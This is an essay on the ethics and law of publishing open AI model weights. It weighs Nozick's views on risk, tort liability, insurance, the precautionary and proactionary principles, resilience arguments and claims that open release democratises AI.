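Nozick would prohibit some boundary crossings even if the victim were paid. Suppose a man says that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month afraid, even if you thought $2,000 a fair price for a broken arm. He could compensate the people he attacked, but nobody would compensate those who feared an attack but were never attacked. Nozick adds that some injuries may be impossible to compensate and that the person responsible may not have the money.

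He would not prohibit every crossing that lacks consent, because sometimes nobody can tell beforehand who the victim will be. For a risky act, he considers three possible rules:

- Prohibit it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm follows.
- Permit it if the person compensates those who are actually harmed.
- Permit it if the person compensates everyone who bore the risk.

Paying everyone who bore the risk seems fairest to Nozick, but he thinks it would usually cost too much to organise. If a release had an expected cost to others of $10 million, each of the world's eight billion people would be owed about an eighth of a cent.

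Nozick's reasons for prohibition all apply to a model that gives beginners serious help with a pathogen. People would fear an epidemic, money cannot compensate the dead, and no developer could pay damages for millions of deaths. If a model instead makes fraud a little easier, the losses are mostly financial. Under Nozick's approach, a developer could publish that model, provided victims had a realistic way to recover their money.

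Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each gains the same freedom in return. This reasoning fits driving, which most adults do, better than it fits publishing leading models, which only a few companies can train while everyone bears the risk. The public gets to use the models, but the people who are harmed may not benefit.

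Acts that are each too safe to worry anybody can also be dangerous together. Nozick thought that banning them all would be too strict, but that choosing which to permit seemed to need some central body. A series of open models, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last, poses this problem. A libertarian who rejects an approval body needs another way to choose which models to permit.

If society prohibits a risky activity, Nozick thinks it sometimes owes compensation to the people it stops. For example, a driver with epilepsy might never have hurt anyone, but a ban would leave them at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars. Nozick thinks the people made safer by the ban should therefore help pay for the driver's taxis. But they owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up an especially dangerous process and has other profitable ways to work.

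A large developer that can still sell access to its model is like the manufacturer, but a hospital or dissident who needs a private copy has a better claim. Supporters of a veto could meet part of that claim by paying for secure private copies for hospitals, or for a safer open model for everyone.

Nozick admitted that he had not fully worked out this principle, and he doubted that the natural-rights tradition could say how much risk is too much. That tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it cannot easily dismiss a small expected harm as trivial. Some libertarians also reject his larger project. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), the philosopher Jared Warren argues that Nozick's defence of a minimal state fails at every step. That failure would weaken the case for giving a state a veto, but it would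 not show that publishers may impose whatever risks they like.

### Publish first, pay later

Many liberals would answer that developers should be free to publish but should pay for any damage that results. No official has to approve a model, and developers have a reason to be careful because they could face a large bill. Endörfer sees compensation as a compromise between banning risky but beneficial activities and freely permitting them. Liability fits the old preference for penalties after publication, but it protects the public only if victims can win their claims.

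In the United States, victims would rely mainly on negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that this duty covers publishing weights, unless a court makes an exception for policy reasons. It is less certain that victims could use product liability, which can make a seller pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of carelessness. Product liability might apply to a company that gives weights away for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not to a publisher with no commercial motive. Courts also haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida held that a Character Technologies chatbot was a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that the court also let claims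 proceed against Google, which had supplied the company with computing infrastructure.

A developer's duty is less clear when a criminal misuses its model. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items, such as guns, liable without proof of carelessness. But in 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard it against thieves who might use it to kill. If a developer knew that its model gave similar help to killers, it would be odd to hold that the developer owed less care when it gave the model to everyone.

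Giving the weights away is not automatically a defence against liability. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) compares the belief that it is to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) made a similar argument about donated food and blood. The common law does not treat the donor's generosity as a defence, although legislatures have created limited exceptions. An open-source licence usually disclaims liability, but a stranger who never accepted the licence has not agreed to the disclaimer.

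American politicians and campaigners disagree about how liability law should change. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis 2026) offers states a model bill that would treat leading AI models as products and let victims recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible. A proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, would also make developers liable for defective designs (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

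The European Union's new product-liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the directive will make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI. It treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A university that publishes weights for research would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes them to attract customers might not be. A model whose licence restricts its use may not qualify as open source. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company that lost money in a cyberattack would have to rely on national law. The EU had planned separate rules on AI liability but has since retreated from them, according to *How Should AI Liability Work?*

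### When liability is enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows most about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers usually know their own models better than officials do, which favours liability. But officials may know more about pathogens and the people trying to make them, and some of that information is secret. Ramakrishnan also warns that liability may discourage a company from looking for dangers, because victims could use the results against it in court.

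Developers may escape lawsuits, which is a strong argument against relying on liability. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. Even if they do, the attacker may have used a copy that a stranger altered, or the developer may be in a country that will not enforce the judgment. American judges sometimes require less proof when a defendant's carelessness made a particular kind of accident more likely and such an accident then happened, but the victim still has to identify the model first.

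Liability costs less to administer than approval when harm is rare, because courts act only after someone sues, whereas an approval body has to examine every model it covers. The difference matters less if the body examines only a few leading models a year, since testing those models costs far less than training them.

Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents, but that activities posing major hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), showed that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. The same division makes sense for model weights, with liability covering ordinary fraud and some form of prior control covering the risk of epidemics.

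Liability gives a publisher less reason to take precautions when it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm to others, for an expected cost of $10 million. A $1 million precaution that removes the whole risk would be worth it for society. But a publisher with $50 million in assets can lose at most that amount, so its expected liability is only $50,000. It would save $950,000 on average by skipping the precaution.

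Liability would make the precaution worthwhile only for a publisher with at least $1 billion to lose, and then only if victims were sure to win. If they won one time in twenty, even a company able to pay the full $10 billion would have an expected liability of $500,000, and would still save money by skipping the precaution. A publisher may take the precaution anyway, out of conscience or to protect its reputation, but the public would then be relying on those motives rather than on liability.

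Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to risk causing more harm than anyone could realistically repair. On that view, the publisher with $50 million acts wrongly even if no harm results.

Richer companies have the same problem with larger disasters. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that can choose among three safety regimes for a model that might cause $200 billion in harm. The last two columns below show the price of each regime plus the expected harm, and the price plus what the developer could expect to pay if it were liable for any harm it caused.

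| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Price plus expected harm | Price plus expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would do best with the comprehensive regime, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer would choose it, because it could then escape liability by spending $50 million. But if the court demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence also doesn't fix the incentive in the smaller example, because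 the publisher would still be spending $1 million to avoid an expected liability of $50,000.

### Repairing liability

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of the poor publisher. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would have to charge at least $10 million, but could charge very little if the publisher took the $1 million precaution, so the publisher would take it. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk, and Ramakrishnan doubts that insurers can foresee all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, warns that AI companies may be unable to get liability insurance at all, and that the richest might cover their own risks while new competitors could not.

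A publisher could instead deposit a bond, which it would lose if the model caused harm. In the same example, the bond would have to be at least $1 billion to make the precaution worthwhile, and a publisher with $50 million could not afford it. It is also hard to say when the publisher should get its money back, because someone could misuse the weights decades later.

Punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, can make up for the chance that a publisher escapes liability. If victims win one case in four, a court could order the publisher to pay four times the damage. But this doesn't help when the publisher can't pay for even the original damage. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed imposing punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, while the publisher can still pay. That could make the publisher more careful about its next release, but a catastrophe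 might happen without a smaller accident first.

If only the misuser were liable, the publisher would expect to pay nothing. This might be acceptable for ordinary fraud, but not for an epidemic, because almost nobody could pay for the damage. Buytaert argues that responsibility should follow control, so users should be responsible for deliberate misuse and developers for how they train and release a model. This rule is better because only the developer can decide not to publish.

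Ramakrishnan considers going further by making directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired independent experts to look for the danger. Directors might take more care if their own savings were at risk, though those savings would cover only a tiny part of the damage. He concludes that no change to liability law is likely to be enough and that leading developers need regulation before harm occurs. In 2024 he had called tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, the best way to regulate AI, but he changed his mind as models began to show highly dangerous capabilities.

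The most promising ways to fix liability also give up part of what made it attractive to liberals. A requirement to buy insurance or deposit a bond before releasing a model is itself a condition on publishing, and a publisher who fails to meet it can be punished even if the model never hurts anyone. Nozick saw that this fits poorly with a presumption in favour of liberty, but he also asked, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?"

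A liberal might still prefer an insurance requirement to a licence, because a publisher turned down by one insurer can try another, and insurers have less reason than officials to care about a model's politics. But if no insurer will cover a model, the requirement amounts to a ban, and the companies that imposed it do not answer to the public. An insurance requirement would also stop many harmless releases by volunteers who have no income to pay a premium. The law could exempt them by requiring insurance only for dangerous models, but then someone would have to decide which models are dangerous before they are published.

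## Who must prove what under the precautionary and proactionary principles

Anyone who has to decide in advance which models are dangerous will often not know how likely the danger is. They need a default rule for whether a developer may publish unless somebody proves the model dangerous, or must wait until somebody proves it safe. Environmental regulators faced this problem decades ago, and many adopted some form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which possible serious harm justifies restriction even without proof. Critics answered with the proactionary principle, which makes the freedom to innovate the default and requires those who would restrict it to justify the restriction.

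### Weak and strong precaution

Governments agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A polluter therefore cannot block a measure just by pointing out that the science is unsettled, but the measure still has to be worth its cost.

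In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It calls for precaution against any threat to health or the environment, even if the harm would be neither serious nor irreversible, and doesn't require the precaution to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

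Neither group was thinking about AI, but both rules are easy to apply to model weights. An official following the Rio rule could order a delay on early evidence that a model helps beginners make a pathogen, without waiting for final proof. Under the Wingspread rule, the developer would have to show that the weights were safe. Sunstein (2003) points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that much then depends on what counts as showing this. A developer can run a laboratory trial and report that beginners did no better with the model than without it, but cannot prove that none of the millions of people who download the model will ever find a harmful use for it.

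Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The last column below applies them to weights.

| Version | General rule | Applied to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty is no reason to rule out regulating a substantial risk | Officials may act on preliminary evidence |
| Margin of safety | Keep activities below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Hold back models that score slightly below the danger level |
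| Best available technology | Require the best safeguards unless the proponent shows no appreciable risk | Publish only after filtering dangerous training data |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the proponent shows no appreciable risk | Publish nothing until the developer shows that the risk is negligible |

Someone can support a veto without accepting the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle. An approval body could allow publication by default and refuse it only when the evidence against a model reached some threshold.

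### Acting first

The philosopher Max More introduced the proactionary principle in 2004 and revised it in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He thought strict precaution in the past would have prevented people from having chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. His principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. They may consider one only if the possible harm is both significantly likely and severe, and they must count the benefits people would lose. They should also deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, keep any restriction in proportion to the danger, and set a time to revisit the decision.

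More allowed for caution. He gave irreversible harms priority over temporary ones and, like the Wingspread group, wanted the process to be open to everyone affected. A developer that decides alone whether to publish would satisfy neither More nor the Wingspread group.

Max More preferred compensating people for harm to banning the activity that caused it. The sociologist Steve Fuller and the legal scholar Veronika Lipińska built on More's proactionary principle in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), a preview of the book, Fuller argued that governments should encourage people to take risks, publicise the results and ensure adequate compensation for anyone harmed. This gives the state a much larger role than most libertarians would want. A public fund could pay the victims of a model whose publisher had no money, but taxpayers would then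 bear the publisher's risk. Fuller also suggests measuring progress by "how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater levels of risk", but people who never hear about a release have not accepted its risks in this way.

American technology policy has its own version of the proactionary principle, permissionless innovation, which allows new technology by default and deals with problems as they appear. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) calls this a starting point for debate that leaves room for government. He accepts restrictions on uranium and bazookas, and would allow precaution against harm that is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" and, according to a table in the book, highly probable. He is more comfortable with precautions that companies and families choose for themselves, so he would have little reason to object if a developer withheld its own weights.

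### When nobody knows the probability

Supporters of the precautionary and proactionary principles disagree about what to do when the evidence does not settle whether a release would start an epidemic. Thierer's exception would cover a release that tests showed would almost certainly start one, and most supporters of precaution would let the developer publish if tests showed that the release almost certainly would not.

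Suppose experts can say only that the chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20. Whether the developer may publish the weights then depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread rule puts it on the developer, who cannot prove safety, so the weights stay private. Under Thierer's rule, the developer can publish because opponents cannot prove danger.

How much evidence people consider enough probably depends on their own position, as *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) observes about fossil fuels. A company that profits from drilling would rather start and fix problems along the way, while neighbours worried about their water would rather wait. With model weights, companies that sell closed models also gain from waiting.

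People also disagree about what counts as technological harm, which *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) identifies as a weakness of both approaches. A rule limited to mass deaths would avoid most of that disagreement, but the probability of such deaths would still be unknown.

### Why strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak versions of the precautionary principle, but that the strong ones lead "in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule that forbids any option until someone proves it safe forbids them all. Publishing a model might help a criminal attack a hospital, but refusing might leave the hospital less able to defend itself. If the developer has to prove that publishing is safe, the approval body should have to prove that refusing is safe, and neither can.

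He argues that strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and they often ignore how unlikely a disaster is. The OECD makes a similar point about energy technologies that could help limit climate change. Since holding them back is also dangerous, regulators have to ask which choice is the precautionary one.

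Supporters of a veto can reply that publishing and refusing are not equally risky, because a developer can publish withheld weights later but can never withdraw published ones. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. Holding weights back for three months would preserve that option, but people would lose whatever they would have gained from the weights during those months.

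In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also proposed a narrower rule, which calls for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Another is that politicians may put off paying for protection whose benefits arrive long after they leave office. He also distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probability, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

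One possible rule for decisions under uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein finds it particularly attractive when outcomes could be extremely bad. But in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, he warns that eliminating the worst case can be very costly, create new uncertain risks, or prevent "miracles". An open model that led to a cure for a major disease would be such a miracle. Since researchers could probably use the same model through a closed service, maximin still favours withholding the weights of a model that could plausibly help to kill millions. It gives much less support to withholding one whose worst likely use is fraud.

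### Errors that people can survive

Max More wants people to learn by acting as well as by planning. He applies this to AI, arguing that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error and so reduces learning. The futurist David Wood quotes this argument in *The Rise of AI Beware Binary Thinking* (2023) and replies that people worried about catastrophe can try to steer AI without giving up its benefits.

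Trial and error works only if people can survive, notice and correct the error. Fuller concedes this when he compares humanity to a seasoned gambler who raises the stakes but "loses affordably".

People also misjudge how large an error might be. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and seriously exposed more than a thousand to radiation. With asbestos, people were slow to notice the error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time researchers had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

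The philosopher Rupert Read thinks risk-takers should bear the burden of proof when a mistake could ruin a whole system, and that people should try to keep the effects of any mistake local. The University of East Anglia's *Are Some Risks Just Too Big to Take* applies his argument to the financial crisis. A company running a closed model can keep many mistakes fairly local because it can switch off a feature after the first bad incident. A company that publishes weights can apply what it learns from an incident only to its next model, and More's requirement to revisit decisions would likewise affect only later models.

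### A worked example

Suppose that publishing a safe model is worth 100 to society, publishing a dangerous one costs 10,000, and withholding a model is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the average value of publishing is

100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*

This is above zero only if *p* is below about 1%.

Now add a test that costs 5, catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. The developer publishes only if the model passes, so one dangerous model in five still gets through. The average value becomes

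100(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p* − 5 = 95 − 2,100*p*

Testing is better than publishing without testing if *p* is above 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600, and better than withholding if *p* is below about 4.5%.

| Chance of danger | Publish untested | Test, and publish if it passes | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 93 | 0 |
| 1% | −1 | 74 | 0 |
| 3% | −203 | 32 | 0 |
| 10% | −910 | −115 | 0 |

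Two people could therefore disagree about the danger by a factor of 70 and still both want the test. They could also dispute every other number in the example.

A supporter of precaution might say that 10,000 is far too low a figure for the harm from a dangerous release. If the figure is 1 million, publishing without testing makes sense only when *p* is below about 0.01%. Above about 0.05%, even a model that passes the test should stay private, because the test misses too many dangerous models. The supporter might also doubt that any test catches 80% of them.

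Defenders of open models would assign a higher value to a safe release. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment*, asked NTIA to start from the position that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks. They cited an estimate that open-source software has created more than $8 trillion in value, and a review of 1,607 code bases that found open-source code in 96% of them. If a safe release is worth 1,000 instead of 100, publishing without testing makes sense up to a 9% chance of danger. But the $8 trillion is the value of all open-source software, and the relevant value here is what one more model adds.

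Delay makes testing harder to justify. If testing takes so long that a safe model loses half its value, the test is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 0.7%, more than ten times the earlier figure. Supporters of permissionless innovation therefore have good reason to ask how long a test will take.

The R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only leads people to get it elsewhere. If a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, refusing to approve this one prevents much less than 10,000 in harm. But the rival's model would also provide much of the benefit. If the harm and the benefit both fall to a tenth of their original size, publishing untested still makes sense only if the chance of harm is below about 1%.

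Sunstein's objection applies to the value of zero assigned to withholding. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the published model would have prevented a separate disaster worth −10,000. Withholding is then worth −100, and publishing without testing is better than withholding if *p* is below about 2%.

Thierer's requirement that harm be highly probable works poorly in this example, because a 3% chance does not meet it, yet publishing without testing at that risk loses 203 on average. He recommends weighing costs against benefits, which can justify restriction even when harm is unlikely, if the catastrophe would be large enough.

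### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not assign a value to *p*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of many similar accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from known rules, but people have no comparable records or rules for catastrophes caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

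They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Most defences against misuse would operate where an attacker tries to do harm, rather than in the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Against biological weapons, suppliers can screen orders and governments can restrict dangerous materials.

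Narayanan and Kapoor think that, with limited exceptions, restricting models makes society less resilient. They oppose bans on open weights and licences for distributing powerful models, partly because enforcement would become harsher as training got cheaper. They also argue that if everyone relied on a few closed models, one flaw could affect everyone, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. They even think it is wrong to remove dual-use abilities from a model, although people would still be free to publish the rest of it.

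Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for better defences is convincing whether or not a veto exists, but it is less clear that better defences make a veto unnecessary. Suppose screening stops 99 of every 100 attempts to obtain a pathogen. If 10 people try, the chance that anyone succeeds is about 10%. If a published model leads 1,000 people to try, about 10 will succeed. The same defence works against both groups, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but whether it is good enough depends on how many people the model helps.

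Critics who expect AI itself to threaten human survival go further. A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) argues that resilience means nothing if humanity goes extinct, and expects AI to surpass human intelligence within about five years unless people change course. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a catastrophe speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero, but they admit that promoting open models could make any future superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to reverse the policy, though a reversal could not recall weights already published.

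### Applying the principles to a near-frontier model

If a company wants to publish a model slightly better than GLM-5.3 and the concern is fraud, the Rio rule, More's principle and permissionless innovation all favour allowing it, because fraud losses are mostly recoverable and criminals already have similar tools. Only a strict reading of the Wingspread statement might prevent publication, if fraud that ruins victims' health counted as a threat.

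Government testers and security companies have already shown that models of this kind can carry out hacking attacks. The Rio rule would support holding the weights back for a few weeks while defenders make repairs, provided the delay does more good than harm. More's principle could support the same delay because it is short and proportionate, though he would discount the danger because people can adapt by installing updates. Thierer would probably prefer a voluntary delay like the one Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3. None of the three positions would offer much reason for a permanent refusal.

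The defaults matter most for biology, because nobody has published a laboratory trial of a model this capable. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence should lead to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to regulation. Max More wants decisions based on science, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for better evidence about risks. All four could support running a trial.

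Supporters of the two principles would disagree about whether the company should have to wait for the test result before publishing. But in the worked example, the test is valuable only because it stops some dangerous models from being published, so if the company publishes whatever the result, the test costs 5 and prevents nothing. Anyone who thinks the test is worth running for that purpose has to accept that the company or an official will withhold a model that fails.

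It seems fair to make the company arrange the trial, since it has the model and wants to publish it. If officials then want to keep the weights private, they should have to show from the results that the danger is serious. People wary of regulation can accept that evidence sometimes meets this burden. The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but new reasoning models led him to support its successor in 2025, according to Wiblin. That law concerns developers' transparency about safety and does not require a licence to publish weights.

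The trial might also be inconclusive, as the 2025 trial with beginners largely was. Strong precaution would then keep the weights private indefinitely, and permissionless innovation would let the company publish at once. Sunstein's idea of accepting some loss now to keep an option open supports a further delay just long enough to repeat the trial with more people. Officials should need new evidence to extend the delay again, because otherwise they could turn it into a permanent ban without proving that the model was dangerous.

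## Whether open release returns decisions to individuals

Even if officials carry the burden of proof, somebody has to judge the evidence. Many defenders of open weights would rather nobody had that job. They argue that once the weights are public, people can decide what to do with AI without asking a company or a government.

### The argument from concentrated power

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is probably the fullest version of this argument. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote it in reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing their development.

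He starts by claiming that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never help someone do harm. The only way to guarantee safety would be to keep the weights from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But people with the weights can do far more than people with only the service, and can build better models faster. If AI became the most powerful technology in history, a few companies would have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. People who wanted power would try to get jobs at those companies or steal from them. An "undemocratic licensing board" would decide who could build such models, and might become the most powerful group in the world.

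Howard also worries about irreversibility, which supporters of a veto usually cite as a reason for one. If licensing concentrates power, the people who benefit may block its repeal. He would regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and secure dangerous equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers. Everyone could then have the models, and he trusts that most people would use them to create and protect.

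He objects to broader controls than a veto on publishing weights. A licensing requirement for model development can keep a newcomer from training a model, while a veto on publication leaves the newcomer free to train a rival model and sell access to it. But under such a veto the developer's staff would still have the weights and outsiders would not, so his complaint about unequal access still applies.

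The open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, is more commercial. NVIDIA published it with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and a later version of the letter lists about 270, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described the two companies as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open models.

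The letter's case for control is that customers who run their own copy of a model cannot become locked into one provider. They can keep their data and the knowledge they build up while using the model, adapt it to their needs and run it wherever they like. These are real advantages, but the passage is about organisations, and many of the signatories would benefit directly. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that companies such as Replit, which builds its service on other developers' models, benefit from cheaper models that they can customise.

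In an essay that August, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so if they lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals" (as reported by Fortune, 2026).

### My use and other people's use

Publishing a model's weights lets people decide how they use AI, but gives them no say over what others become able to do to them. An accountant who downloads an open model, for example, can decide which clients' files to give it and alter it if she likes. But the same release lets a stranger use the model to forge invoices and send them to her, and she can't keep the model from other people by choosing not to use it herself.

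The developer decides whether to publish the weights, and everyone who downloads them then decides what to do with them. In October 2026 Meta released a large model called Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Two months earlier Meta had made its independent board, instead of Zuckerberg, responsible for approving its safety criteria for releases, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. This is a check on Zuckerberg, but a company's board does not answer to everyone a release might endanger.

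A closed model doesn't give the accountant a say either. Its developer chooses which of the stranger's requests to refuse, and can change those choices without asking her. So the argument about her exposure to other people shows only that open release doesn't solve the problem, and it doesn't justify letting closed companies do as they please.

People often call open release "democratising AI", which hides the difference between using a model and having a say over its release. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four meanings in use:

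- letting more people use AI
- letting more people help to develop it
- sharing the profits
- sharing influence over decisions about how people use, develop and distribute it.

The last of these, democratising governance, can conflict with the others, because the public may prefer to restrict access to some models. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new poisons. Few people need the tool itself, so a small group could run it under controls and everyone could still have the medicines.

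Researchers tend to use the word "democratisation" loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75% of the papers it examined for the theme did not give a reason for democratising anything. The stated goals were mainly wider access and use.

Howard asks what would happen if everyone had the full power of AI, and compares this to earlier thinkers asking what would happen if everyone had the vote. The comparison suits democratic governance better than open release, because someone with a dangerous model can act alone, whereas a malicious voter has only a small share in a joint decision. Seger and colleagues notice a similar gap in the reasoning of Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI. He published his company's models because he objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling powerful technology, but he did not say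 who should make the high-stakes decision to publish.

Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it. This goes too far, since a dissident's private model is valuable to her even if most of her neighbours would prefer her not to have it. Seger and colleagues are more convincing when they say that publishing a model does not amount to consulting anyone.

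### How much control individuals gain

The right to run a model is of little use without a machine that can hold it. Three models from the second half of 2026 illustrate the range of hardware required.

| Model | Number of weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | A Mac or PC |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Two Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | A server with eight specialised chips |

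Moonshot AI stores the weights in a four-bit format, according to its *Kimi K3*. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop. AMD, which makes AI chips, describes fitting them on one of its eight-chip servers. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users at once.

Software can reduce these requirements. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes a program that runs a model of about Kimi K3's size with only 25 GB of working memory, though slowly. A hobbyist may accept the slow speed, but a small business that needs answers all day probably would not.

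Most individuals who want to use the largest open models will therefore go through a hosting company, which runs the weights on its own machines and charges for access. Meta named seven hosts for Muse Spark Open on the day it released the model. A customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can move to another and keep using the same model, which is impossible with a closed model that only its developer runs. But the customer still depends on whichever host they choose, because that host receives their prompts and can log them or close the account. Meta also kept some control over law-abiding businesses, because its licence limits commercial use.

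Access to the same weights does not make people equally powerful. A government or a large company can run thousands of copies of Kimi K3, while an individual struggles to run one. Howard's fear that a few groups will dominate could therefore come true even if every developer published everything, though outsiders could still study the model those groups were using.

Small models give individuals much more control. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* reports that Meta published Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence for use on people's own computers. Mattheij (2026), in *Local Inference with LLMs*, explains why his small firm runs models locally. The firm writes confidential reports on companies for sale, usually finishing a draft on Friday afternoon, a few hours before it is due. An AI model can catch errors that tired staff miss, but sending the draft to an outside service would break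 the firm's confidentiality agreements. Mattheij also doubts he could trust everyone who works at such a service.

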